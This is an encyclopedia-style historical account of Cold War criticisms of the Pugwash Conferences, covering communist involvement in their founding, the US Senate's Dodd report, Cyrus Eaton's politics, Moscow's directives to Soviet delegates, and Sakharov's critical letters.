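# Criticisms of the Pugwash Conferences: Soviet influence, propaganda and effectiveness

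## What the Pugwash Conferences were and how they worked

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons, disarmament and the prevention of war. The first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada. The village's name came to refer to the conferences, the committee that ran them and the national groups that grew up around them. During the Cold War, American, British and Soviet scientists, some of whom had worked on bomb projects, met for days at a time. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who organised them for many years.

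The Pugwash Conferences attracted suspicion from the start. Western critics held that Moscow controlled the Soviet delegates and used the meetings for propaganda, and that the Western scientists who met them were naive or worse. Other critics thought that Pugwash's admirers credited it with arms-control treaties that governments would have signed anyway. Much of this argument goes back to the founding of the conferences. Communists had a real part in it, and the founders adopted rules that kept most of the discussion private.

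### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

On 1 March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat well outside the official exclusion zone. That December the British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned in a BBC broadcast that such weapons endangered the human race, and he then began recruiting eminent scientists to sign a joint statement. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death in April 1955. Russell read it to a packed press conference at Caxton Hall, London, on 9 July 1955.

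*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which had eleven signatories, argued that war itself had to be abolished, because a war with hydrogen bombs might end human life and no peacetime promise not to use them would survive the outbreak of fighting. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger. The signatories also promised to try to avoid wording that would please one camp more than the other.

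Keeping that promise took some bargaining. Russell was a long-standing anti-communist who in the late 1940s had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. He thought little of the communist demand for a simple ban on nuclear weapons, yet he added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce them. According to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (Bone, 2001), he admitted privately that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". The American geneticist Hermann Muller signed only with a footnote in which he said that any such agreement must mean a balanced reduction of all armaments. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, also added footnotes, one of which limits the renunciation of war to war "as a means of settling differences between States". On its face, that wording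 does not cover civil wars and revolutions.

### The communist peace movement and the trouble with "peace"

Joliot-Curie won a Nobel Prize for chemistry in 1935 and joined the French Communist Party in 1942, while active in the Resistance. After the war he ran France's atomic energy commission until 1950, when the government removed him for telling a party congress that communist scientists would never help make war on the Soviet Union. By 1955 he was president of two international bodies that are important to the case against Pugwash.

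The World Federation of Scientific Workers, founded in London in 1946, linked scientists' unions and associations in many countries. Its constitution opened it to every political view, but communists were prominent among its leaders. The World Peace Council, founded in Warsaw in 1950, ran mass campaigns against nuclear weapons and received substantial Soviet money through the Soviet Peace Committee, its national section in Moscow. Western governments regarded both as front organisations, seemingly independent bodies that a party or state runs secretly or indirectly.

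The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), accepts that the peace movement began as a classic communist front. In 1949 its leaders condemned Yugoslavia and broke with the Yugoslav peace committee because Stalin had quarrelled with Tito. The Soviet party leadership told its representatives what line to take before each meeting of the movement's leaders, but those instructions often repeated what the representatives had themselves recommended after talking to Joliot-Curie and others. Joliot-Curie also did not always follow Moscow's instructions. In January 1955 he declared that a nuclear war could destroy all human life. Moscow, which by then considered this view defeatist, sent urgent orders to get him to back down. He refused, and in June he said much the same to a World Peace Council assembly in Helsinki.

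Soviet campaigning had meanwhile made many people in the West distrust the word "peace". In the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, the movement demanded a ban on nuclear weapons. It claimed more than half a billion signatures, a great many from communist countries, but also some 17 million from Italy and 15 million from France. A ban would have weakened the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the United States had the stronger nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union had the larger ground forces in Europe. Western governments also wanted inspection in place before anyone disarmed. Someone could therefore sign sincerely and still be supporting a Soviet negotiating position. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn refused to sign Russell's statement for roughly this reason, writing that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions and peace conferences for propaganda.

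Those who did take part risked being called fellow travellers, a Cold War label for people who sympathised with communism without belonging to the party. This charge was harder to settle than that of being a "front", because evidence about money and orders can show who runs an organisation, whereas almost anyone who favoured talks with Moscow could be suspected of sympathy. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how Pugwash's leaders used the word "peace" carefully, aware of its connotations in the West.

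### Who founded Pugwash?

The idea of a conference came from the communist side. The World Federation of Scientific Workers had been calling for one since 1951. When Joliot-Curie put the plan to Russell in January 1955, Russell resisted. He told Einstein that a statement by a few eminent people would do more, because a conference would be slow to organise, face visa problems and end in disagreements that would weaken any public effect. In April Russell met Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist at University College London who was acting for Joliot-Curie, and the draft that followed opened with a call for scientists to confer. Roberts concludes that Joliot-Curie added this call, and that without him and the federation Pugwash might not have happened.

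Participants and archivists on Russell's side give a different account. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) credited Russell with starting the movement. He also recalled that he and Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the United States, had worked out an agenda for an East-West meeting by 1955. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* likewise treats Russell's sponsorship as indispensable.

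These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The correspondence of 1955 leaves little doubt that the call for a conference came from the federation. But the federation had pressed for one for four years without success, because non-communists were wary of anything it convened. Burhop himself wrote that the difficulty was finding a sponsor who was eminent and impartial enough. Russell, who had a record of hostility to Soviet communism, could be that sponsor.

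Soviet archives offer evidence on whether Moscow was behind Joliot-Curie. In the spring of 1955 he discussed Russell's draft with Ilya Ehrenburg, a Soviet writer and emissary to the peace movement, and wondered aloud whether to break off the talks. Ehrenburg asked the party leadership for instructions, and the leadership asked in return what Joliot-Curie thought Russell wanted. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist whom Russell had invited to sign, drafted a reply requesting changes and submitted it for party approval before sending it. No Soviet scientist signed. This evidence suggests that Soviet leaders followed the project closely and had a channel of communication with it, but were reacting to something others had begun.

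### From New Delhi to Nova Scotia

Russell wanted a meeting with "no obvious preponderance either of Communists or of anti-Communists". Recruiting was slow. Muller declined to help, partly because Americans would be suspicious of anyone who took part. In 1956 the organisers settled on New Delhi, where Prime Minister Nehru was sympathetic, and invited about thirty scientists for January 1957. Some twenty had accepted by October, but the organisers did not have the £8,000 or so that the plan needed.

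Rotblat would not take even £500 from the World Federation of Scientific Workers because he feared losing the Americans. Burhop, who did much of the organising, assured his federation colleagues that there would be "nothing to indicate that any organisation, including the WFSW, has played any part". The federation's role was hidden but useful, since Burhop's contacts helped to bring in the Soviet scientists. The federation did not control the meeting, though a suspicious reader could take Burhop's assurance as describing a front. It did not pay for the meeting, and Russell and Rotblat had the final say on who attended.

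The Delhi meeting never took place. Rotblat blamed the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, while Burhop, writing that December, mainly blamed money problems. The organisers turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist from Cleveland whose open friendliness towards Moscow would later embarrass them. Within days of the Manifesto's release, Eaton had offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, his birthplace. He now paid for travel and lodging, and his staff handled the practical arrangements.

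Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there from 7 to 10 July 1957. Accounts differ on whether three or four Soviets attended. The closing statement (Pugwash, 1957) carries twenty names, three of them Soviet, and the physicists Leo Szilard and John Foster, who attended but are not listed, bring the total to twenty-two. Five of these twenty-two came from communist states, three from the Soviet Union and one each from China and Poland. Anne Eaton (1957), then Cyrus Eaton's hostess and soon his wife, told her father in a letter that four Soviets had flown in. The fourth was Vladimir Pavlichenko, who appears in the group photograph but not among the signatories. Burhop came as support staff and stayed off the official list. He told a colleague that he had chosen this so that the British party would not look too left-wing, but Bone writes that Russell arranged it.

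The participants split into three committees, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. They judged the radiation hazard from nuclear tests up to then to be small compared with natural ones, though worth watching, and estimated that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright. On weapons control, they thought that mutual confidence would not come suddenly and that "even small agreements covering limited fields could be of great importance".

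Two later treaties of that limited kind often come up in arguments about Pugwash's influence. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles.

### The working rules

Pugwash had no formal membership or written constitution, and people attended by invitation only. The Continuing Committee, a small East-West group that first met in December 1957, chose the venues and programmes and issued the invitations, often on personal recommendation. An invitation one year did not guarantee another.

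The first committee consisted of Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. In 1958 it grew to nine, with three members from each of these countries. From 1962 each country had two members, and the other three seats went to Eastern Europe, Western Europe and either India or Japan. Communist states held one of the five seats at the start and three of the nine afterwards. A determined critic would also count Powell on the Soviet side, since he was a leading figure in the World Federation of Scientific Workers and later succeeded Joliot-Curie as its president, but that side still could not have outvoted the rest.

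National groups formed the other half of the structure, numbering ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each sent the committee an annual report and a financial contribution. Each also had some freedom to run its own affairs, though what this meant varied by country. In the Soviet Union, the group belonged to the state-funded Academy of Sciences, which selected and instructed the participants.

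The encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences* says that participants came "as individuals" and not as representatives of governments or institutions. This was mostly accurate for British and American professors. But as early as 1955, Muller told Russell that participants from communist countries "must be regarded as delegates". Kraft and Sachse also point out that Rotblat and Rabinowitch were political outsiders at home, while the Soviet committee members had direct links to the Kremlin. Because the Soviet scientists did not speak only for themselves, there was more reason to suspect them, but Western governments also had more reason to care what they said.

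Reporters were kept out of the discussions, and participants followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Confidentiality was meant to let scientists try out ideas without having to defend them in the newspapers. The privacy was never complete, though. After the early conferences, Eaton's office sent the proceedings to heads of government as well as to participants, and in September 1958 nearly 10,000 people filled a hall in Vienna to hear Pugwash speakers. Governments and newspapers could also quote the public declarations for their own ends, regardless of what had been said in private.

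The Pugwash Conferences were an early form of what diplomats now call Track II diplomacy, in which people from rival states hold unofficial talks and can carry ideas back to their governments. The Continuing Committee kept cursory minutes and preferred to settle delicate business in person or by telephone. Because the records are thin, it is hard to prove that a conversation at Pugwash changed a minister's mind, and just as hard to rule out that somebody was using the conversation for other purposes.

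Arguments about Pugwash tend to conflate three questions: who controlled the participants, whose interests the meetings served, and whether the meetings changed policy. Control depends on how participants were selected, what instructions they received and what penalties they faced. It does not determine whose interests the meetings served, since a delegate under orders may still carry a message that both governments need, and an independent delegate may unknowingly help the other side. Whether the meetings changed policy depends on what governments would have done without them, which cannot be settled by establishing who controlled the participants or who benefited.

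## Why Western governments distrusted Pugwash

The Internal Security Subcommittee, a United States Senate body that investigated communist influence, made the fullest official case against the conferences. In May 1961 it released *Pugwash Conferences*, a 139-page staff analysis that historians call the Dodd report after Thomas Dodd, the Connecticut Democrat who led the campaign against Pugwash. Dodd called the meetings "communist conclaves" and regarded the Americans who attended as dupes.

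### The Senate staff's argument

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted all fifteen of the staff's conclusions in its newsletter later that year. In them, the staff wrote that some of the founders had long records of supporting communist causes and that one was a leading French communist, evidently meaning Joliot-Curie. They also said that Eaton, whose money had made the conferences possible, had shown "strong and unconcealed sympathy for Soviet policies", and that Moscow had rewarded him and some American scientists with flattering honours.

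The staff then compared the two delegations. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which worked under party discipline, chose the Soviet participants, who included senior figures from the party and the military establishment. The Americans came as individual scientists and had far less political, diplomatic and military experience. The staff believed that the Soviet side used this advantage to claim ideological leadership and press for unanimous statements, and that it encouraged Americans to feel that an international discipline outranked their duty to their own government.

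The staff thought that Moscow wanted to discredit American nuclear policy, make its own policy look respectable and weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression. The meetings also admitted delegations from communist countries that the United States did not recognise, such as China. A "veil of secrecy" covered the proceedings, which nobody had published in the United States, although Khrushchev had a copy. The staff concluded that the Americans did not understand how international communism operated in science or how the Academy answered to the party.

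The staff were right about Joliot-Curie's politics, Eaton's money and the Academy's role. Their complaint about secrecy was weaker, since Khrushchev was only one of the heads of government who received the proceedings. Their argument also assumed that a politically trained Soviet delegate would usually get the better of an American physicist in private discussions, but there was little evidence for this. The historian Paul Rubinson, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, points out that Dodd relied on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. Such coverage shows that communists liked the conferences, but it is poor evidence of who persuaded whom there.

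The subcommittee's staff noted that their finding about international discipline and enforced unanimity might not apply to the most recent conference, held in Moscow at the end of 1960. The American party there included two men who were about to advise President Kennedy, so the picture of unworldly scientists facing experienced operators was already out of date when the subcommittee published it.

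Dodd took the charges to the public anyway. Eaton (1961) wrote to Russell, Rotblat and others on 18 June that the senator had appeared on Cleveland television the night before, repeating that Soviet scientists were "political tools of an international conspiracy" and had deceived the Americans who met them. Eaton enclosed photographs of Soviet scientists from *Life* magazine, some of them Pugwash participants, and professed shock that the Senate could put its name to such a false report. This did little to answer the charges, because nobody had denied that the Soviet scientists were brilliant, and brilliant scientists can still be under orders.

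Conservative senators repeated the charges in 1963, during Senate hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They accused Soviet scientists of having lied at the Moscow conference to Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who later became Kennedy's science adviser, while "planning [nuclear tests] all the time". The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, which made the accusation plausible but does not establish that the scientists who spoke to Wiesner knew of any such plan. In 1964 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a 107-page sequel, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, on Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament.

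### Cyrus Eaton's politics

Eaton was the easiest target. In a television interview in May 1958 he accused the FBI and other agencies of running a police state whose surveillance went further than the Gestapo's. Francis Walter, chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, announced a subpoena. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), most American newspapers took Eaton's side, and he was so keen to testify that he went to Washington and argued with Walter in person, but the subpoena never arrived.

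Eaton's dealings with Khrushchev did him more harm, and gave hostile observers visible links between Pugwash and Moscow to point to. In September 1958 he visited Moscow and travelled straight on to the Pugwash conference in Austria. Critics said that his talks in Moscow violated the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments in order to defeat American measures, and Dodd threatened to enforce it when Eaton toured Eastern Europe in 1960. That May, after Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and Khrushchev had walked out of the Paris summit, Khrushchev delayed his flight from Orly airport to talk with the Eatons in front of the cameras. In July Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize in Pugwash itself, before a crowd of about 5,000, and Skobeltsyn of the Continuing Committee gave a speech at the ceremony.

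Still, calling Eaton a naive fellow traveller is too simple. He was inviting thinkers from different countries to his house before the first scientists' conference, and in 1956 a Soviet metallurgist and a Chinese academic discussed the Middle East there with an American diplomat and others. Eaton saw scientists as one part of a wider effort to get educated people talking across political divides, and the conviction behind it was much the same as theirs. He also reasoned as a businessman, believing that Russians who saw American houses, food and cars would want them too, and that this would do more to change the Soviet Union than any threat. Sachse lists proposals he made, such as recognising China and having Khrushchev and Eisenhower exchange visits, that were controversial at the time but not absurd. American presidents later took up the recognition of China, and Khrushchev visited the United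 States in 1959.

The defence has limits. His hosts in Prague and Budapest noticed that he knew little about Europe and was badly informed about the German question, which was central to the crisis he hoped to calm. He also took Khrushchev's peaceful intentions largely on trust. He seems to have reached his views independently and held them consistently, but to have been far less sceptical of Moscow than of Washington.

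### The break with Eaton

The American scientists could not control what Eaton said, so it mattered little to them whether he was naive. He held other meetings at Pugwash under the same name, and reporters rarely distinguished these from the scientists' conferences. In June 1960 the Continuing Committee spent much of a three-day meeting on the problem. Powell wanted to avoid any formal break with Eaton because he had influence with newspapers and officials. Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet chemist on the committee, thought a competent press officer would be enough.

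The Americans lost patience with Eaton in September, when a news agency reported that he had said "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and the two other American committee members, the geneticist Bentley Glass and the chemist Harrison Brown, replied in a letter to the press, which FAS reprinted in *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960). They wrote that scientists had initiated and directed the conferences, and that Eaton had generously paid for three of the first five without trying to influence their programme or conclusions. But they said his "increasingly active and controversial role in political affairs" now gave a false impression of the scientists, and that from then on he could come only as a guest. They added that the committee had never explored holding a conference in the United States,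 so the State Department could not have prevented one.

The break with Eaton came eight months before the Senate staff published their analysis, which still gave prominence to his sympathies. It also led to the replacement of his assistant Betty Royon, who had run the conference secretariat. For the Moscow meeting, the committee chose Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's interpreter, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man. The scientists had wanted to look less pro-Soviet in the American press, but the Senate staff would have found Pavlichenko much more alarming.

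### Getting to Moscow

The committee first planned the Moscow conference for April 1960 but postponed it because too few suitable Americans had accepted. By "suitable" the organisers meant people who were sympathetic to Pugwash and on good terms with the government. The next date, in September, fell during the presidential election campaign, and several Americans withdrew. Wiesner told an emergency committee meeting in London that his colleagues feared attacks at home if they went, and that they had spent two years trying to win their government's support and now seemed close to getting it.

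In May 1959 Rabinowitch told Rotblat that the conferences had two aims. One was to rouse the world's scientists, which they could do whether or not anyone thought them respectable. The other, which he considered more important, was to carry messages between governments, and for that they needed the trust of the "establishments". For the private meetings he wanted people such as Anthony Buzzard, a former head of British naval intelligence, and Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. He was ready to do without Powell and the chemist Linus Pauling, a famous campaigner against nuclear tests.

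The Western delegations remained politically mixed. Pauling attended four conferences between 1958 and 1962, alongside cautious insiders like Wiesner and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. This mix gave Pugwash some protection against the charge that it had a single political line, but it also meant that critics could always find a participant to object to.

The organisers also answered the charge of secrecy by describing the meetings as "private but not secret", meaning closed to the press but reported to governments. They began using the phrase at the Baden conference of 1959, where journalists were pestering participants for interviews. For the Moscow conference, Wiesner wanted as little publicity as possible without giving an impression of absolute secrecy, and the committee ruled that nobody, including Eaton, could issue statements without consulting it. The distinction did not satisfy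 the Senate staff, who objected that the American public could not read what Khrushchev could. Unofficial diplomacy probably cannot meet that objection, because it depends on confidentiality.

The conference finally opened at the end of November 1960, after the election. Most participants from both sides thought it a success. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, soon to be one of Kennedy's advisers, put the incoming administration in early contact with Soviet officials. Wiesner also reported to the State Department that Moscow was willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban.

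### The cost to participants

Suspicion could harm scientists even when no charge was proved. Michel Magat, a French scientist, told Rabinowitch in 1958 that American officials had delayed his visa until it was too late to attend a radiation conference in Vermont. He suspected a link with 1952, when they had refused him a visa over what he called his "pacifist activities". In June 1960 Dodd's subcommittee ordered Pauling to name those who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear tests, which 11,021 scientists from 49 countries had signed. Pauling refused because he feared reprisals against them. He continued to refuse during four hours of questioning that October, as FAS reported, and the hearings adjourned without a decision on whether to seek a contempt citation.

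FBI scrutiny of Pugwash is much less well documented than the pressure from Congress. In a letter to Rotblat in May 1958, Eaton complained that the FBI, the CIA and Walter's committee were monitoring participants and passing false stories about foreign scientists to politicians and reporters. He had good reason to think that the authorities were watching him, but the letter does not prove his accusations, and he wrote it in the same month that he attacked the FBI on television.

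Some scientists had doubts too. In an early survey by Rabinowitch, 13 of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who replied opposed the meetings, either because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. Rotblat found that 48 per cent of British respondents were in favour, 27 per cent were against and the rest were indifferent.

The American Pugwash group constantly worried about money, and the break with Eaton made the problem worse. In June 1963 Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who ran the group, wrote that it had "practically no funds at hand". That year it approached about thirty foundations, and at least twenty-two gave it nothing. It estimated that it needed $50,000 a year and usually managed on about half. By 1967 its partner, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was again asking Eaton for $10,000.

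How much of this was due to anti-communism is uncertain. The clearest case is from 1960, when Ford Foundation representatives told the Americans that to get money for a conference in Vermont they should replace leaders such as Rabinowitch with more "reliable" people. The group changed nothing, and Ford paid anyway. Brown complained in 1964 that the larger foundations were "jittery". But most of the refusals Rubinson quotes are routine: the foundation did not support conferences, or had committed its funds elsewhere. Feld observed in 1965 that old supporters were now giving to civil rights. Suspicion probably hurt Pugwash's finances most by making the one rich and willing donor unacceptable.

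### From suspicion to use

British officials at first described the conferences as "communist front gatherings" and were still unsure about them in 1959. For the Moscow conference, they turned to John Cockcroft, a physicist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, to choose British participants who were both good scientists and politically dependable. Within two years the Foreign Office was convinced enough of the benefits to back the two conferences of 1962, in Cambridge and London. According to Sachse, the Foreign Office also tried to influence who was in the British delegation and what they would say.

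Washington moved in the same direction. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told Rabinowitch in March 1960 that he was "not at all sure" of the conferences' value, but he later attended one, as did other government advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. Kennedy sent the conferences messages of greeting. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe American delegates who kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show their foreign counterparts that they were worth talking to. But the change was never complete. In the same period, the State Department forbade members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices.

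Officials in London and Washington wanted to influence Pugwash but be able to deny any connection with it if necessary. In 1963 the Foreign Office asked the Americans for the names of their delegates to the Dubrovnik conference and whether they intended to plant official views there. In 1965 it learned that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants but sent no representative, which made it easier to "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting".

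The reversal does not prove that the original suspicion was foolish. The Soviet delegates were the same sort of people in 1962 as in 1958 and still answered to Moscow, but the West now sent people who could hold their own and report back. The danger that the Senate staff described was real enough to need managing, but officials who looked closely decided that they could manage it and that the contacts were worth having. Barring Western scientists from the meetings would have lost those contacts.

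Chinese officials' rejection of Pugwash weakens the idea that it was a communist instrument. By 1960 they considered it too dominated by Soviet, American and British interests to be useful, and they sent no delegation again until 1985. The historian Gordon Barrett explains in another chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book that the scientists' treatment of Eaton helped to confirm this view.

The arrangement with Washington weakened under President Johnson. In September 1964, during a conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, Wiesner and Doty asked for the usual presidential greeting. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused, joking that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official had warned him of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery" in an election year. Rubinson finds little sign that Johnson could seriously have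 expected such an attack. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's second analysis ran to October 1964, so its staff were probably working on it at the time, and Johnson later said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever called him soft on communism.

The same conference angered the State Department. The Continuing Committee announced that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior Soviet specialist, told Feld that the conference had been a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld answered that access to influential Eastern scientists was worth an occasional small propaganda gain for Moscow. Glass denied that the Soviets had manipulated anyone, because he thought the plan had less support among Americans than the government believed. But the physicist Alvin Weinberg had watched Soviet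 delegates insist "relentlessly and skillfully" on their own wording, and he warned Feld that Pugwash would be much less useful if the State Department lost interest.

At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, Feld took a more "establishment" line than he otherwise would have, because he knew that people in Washington regarded the meeting as a test. Thompson was still dissatisfied and warned that the government might stop being sympathetic to such meetings. The Americans nevertheless declined to silence their colleagues, and the statements on Vietnam grew more critical. Official pressure therefore changed what some Western participants said, but they could also refuse to comply. Those who refused lost access but were not punished.

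By 1967 Feld and his colleagues worried more about being taken for tools of their own government. That February the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had for years secretly financed student, academic and cultural groups. Feld assured colleagues that the agency's front foundations had all turned Pugwash down, and joked that the CIA must have thought the group too unreliable or too ineffectual to support. Rabinowitch was less certain. He recalled $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, which had channelled CIA money, but thought the gift might have come before that began. He knew of no CIA attempt to influence Pugwash, but said that Brown and Frederick Seitz, senior figures in both Pugwash and the National Academy of Sciences, wanted some influence over the American participants' political behaviour. He doubted that they would have much success.

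## Soviet control of delegates and the charge of propaganda

Historians know much more about what the Soviet Communist Party wanted from Pugwash than Feld and Rabinowitch, who could only guess, knew about what the CIA wanted. Some of the instructions to Soviet participants survive in archives that began to open in the 1990s. In a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, the historian Fabian Lüscher used the papers of Topchiev and the Soviet Pugwash group to trace how Moscow prepared its delegations up to 1960. His findings support much of what Western critics suspected about the delegates, but give less support to the claim that Moscow ran the conferences.

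### How Moscow prepared a delegation

The party leadership had to approve delegates in advance. For the 1957 conference, the Presidium of the Central Committee, then the party's highest body, approved Topchiev, Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and Pavlichenko. According to Doubravka Olšáková, another contributor to the book, Russell had invited the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and a colleague, Nikolai Nuzhdin, but Moscow stopped both from going. Kapitsa did take part in 1960, when the conference was held in Moscow and he did not have to leave the country.

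The Academy of Sciences handled the practical side, and Topchiev did most of this work for Pugwash. He had joined the party in 1932, served as a deputy minister for higher education after the war, and become the Academy's chief scientific secretary and a vice-president. He often acted as the link between the Academy's governing board and the party leadership, and he reported on his foreign trips to the Central Committee or to Khrushchev.

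Before each conference, the Soviet delegates received written directives. Those for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, were twelve pages long. They were issued in the name of the Academy's governing board, but Lüscher treats them as the party's instructions. The delegates' main task was to "mobilize scientists" to fight for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to tests. The Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and was announcing a unilateral halt, while the United States was about to begin a series in the Pacific, so an immediate end to testing would have suited Moscow.

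The delegates were also to open by stating that the first artificial satellites had begun a new era, and that mankind now had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. This was partly a threat, since the rockets that launched satellites could in theory carry warheads to the United States. On radiation, they were to link weapons tests with cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage, but to maintain that civil nuclear installations posed no danger. This may be the most troubling instruction, because while any government might tell a delegation what to say about foreign policy, here the authorities were giving scientists the answer to a scientific question that Soviet researchers had only begun to study.

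Later directives reflected current events. At Kitzbühel, Austria, in September 1958, the delegates were to get the conference to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. At Baden in 1959, they were to insist on a permanent end to all nuclear tests and rebut Western objections about verification and underground explosions.

It is harder to tell how closely the delegates followed these orders, because little evidence survives of the informal conversations in which they could most easily have departed from them. In public they were clearly loyal to their government. At Kitzbühel Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western participants took it as proof that Soviet scientists simply repeated their government's position. Topchiev, who had an interest in reporting success, told the Academy afterwards that his delegation had persuaded these participants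 to see the telegram instead as a sign of Soviet scientists' influence on the government.

After each conference, the Soviet delegation reported to the Academy and the party. Lüscher describes the language of these reports as "speaking Bolshevik", the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for using party vocabulary to show loyalty. The official statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described the atmosphere as cordial and constructive, but the Soviet delegates wrote in their own report that the Americans had picked arguments from the start, and they named Doty as a repeat offender. The delegates needed permission to attend the next conference, so they had good reason to stress their battles and their obedience, which makes their reports better evidence of what the party wanted to hear than of what happened.

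Within these limits Topchiev had some freedom. At Lac Beauport, Szilard suggested unofficial disarmament talks between small groups of Americans and Soviets. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev that June, with the support of the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme and the minister responsible for it. The party leadership agreed within weeks, although the talks did not take place until 1960. In October 1959 Topchiev passed the leadership a paper in which Szilard defended a balance of terror, the idea that each side's ability to destroy the other could keep the peace. The leadership disliked this argument, and Topchiev made clear that he did too, calling the paper a "cynical price list of cities". He advised against publishing it in the Soviet press because the editors would have to attack it, which might damage relations with a Pugwash participant.

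### Intelligence officers

Pavlichenko interpreted at the first conference and, according to Lüscher, also monitored it for the KGB. Elsewhere, Lüscher calls him a KGB informant. Lüscher cites earlier histories, not a KGB file, so Pavlichenko's rank and orders remain unclear. His involvement with Pugwash went beyond interpreting, as he also co-wrote several Soviet books about it.

The evidence about Theodor Němec, the secretary of the Czechoslovak Pugwash committee, is firmer. Citing a file in the Czech state police archives, Olšáková identifies him as a long-term agent of both Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence. He also worked for the World Federation of Scientific Workers in Prague and later became vice-director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

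Intelligence officers could report on colleagues and Western participants, and a Soviet scientist who knew an officer was present would probably have been more careful. Their presence does not show that they decided the conferences' conclusions. Western governments that briefed their participants and questioned them afterwards also wanted to know what the other side had said, but their scientists could refuse to help without losing the right to travel.

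### The Czechoslovak group

Moscow's control extended to its allies. National Pugwash groups in the Soviet bloc were attached to the academies of sciences, which the party controlled. In July 1960 František Šorm, the president of the Czechoslovak Academy, decided to ignore Russell's invitation to the Moscow conference. Soviet officials went to the Czechoslovak party leadership, had the decision reversed and then dictated which Czechoslovak scientists should attend.

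Olšáková calls the arrangement "restricted internationalism", meaning Moscow tolerated cooperation with the West for as long as it served Soviet aims. The restrictions changed over time. After Czechoslovakia hosted the 1964 conference, its delegates proposed a peace research institute for Eastern Europe. Party officials were not interested, and under Soviet pressure they also rejected a plan for Doty, Henry Kissinger and another Harvard professor to visit Prague for talks in May 1965. The Czechoslovak scientists kept pressing, and the party eventually agreed to renewed work on European security. In May 1967 the scientists hosted meetings of two Pugwash study groups, including one on European security that involved Kissinger.

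For a few years, the Soviet delegation was one of the most active in Pugwash, even though Moscow could overrule it at any time. Its members had projects of their own, and some of these succeeded.

### Sakharov's letters

The most serious criticism of the Soviet delegates came from Andrei Sakharov, a fellow member of their Academy who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming the country's best-known dissident. He wrote to Pugwash in 1975, the year he won the Nobel Peace Prize, and again in 1982, after the authorities had banished him to the closed city of Gorky. He wrote the second letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it arrived too late for the meeting and reached the West only months later.

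*Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, recounts that Sakharov described Soviet participants in his 1982 letter as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He thought this made the meetings less valuable for discussing world security. He linked the decline of détente with the growth of Soviet military power, the invasion of Afghanistan, repression in Poland and the closed nature of Soviet society. In the letters, he asked Pugwash to judge both superpowers by the same standards and to defend human rights and persecuted scientists.

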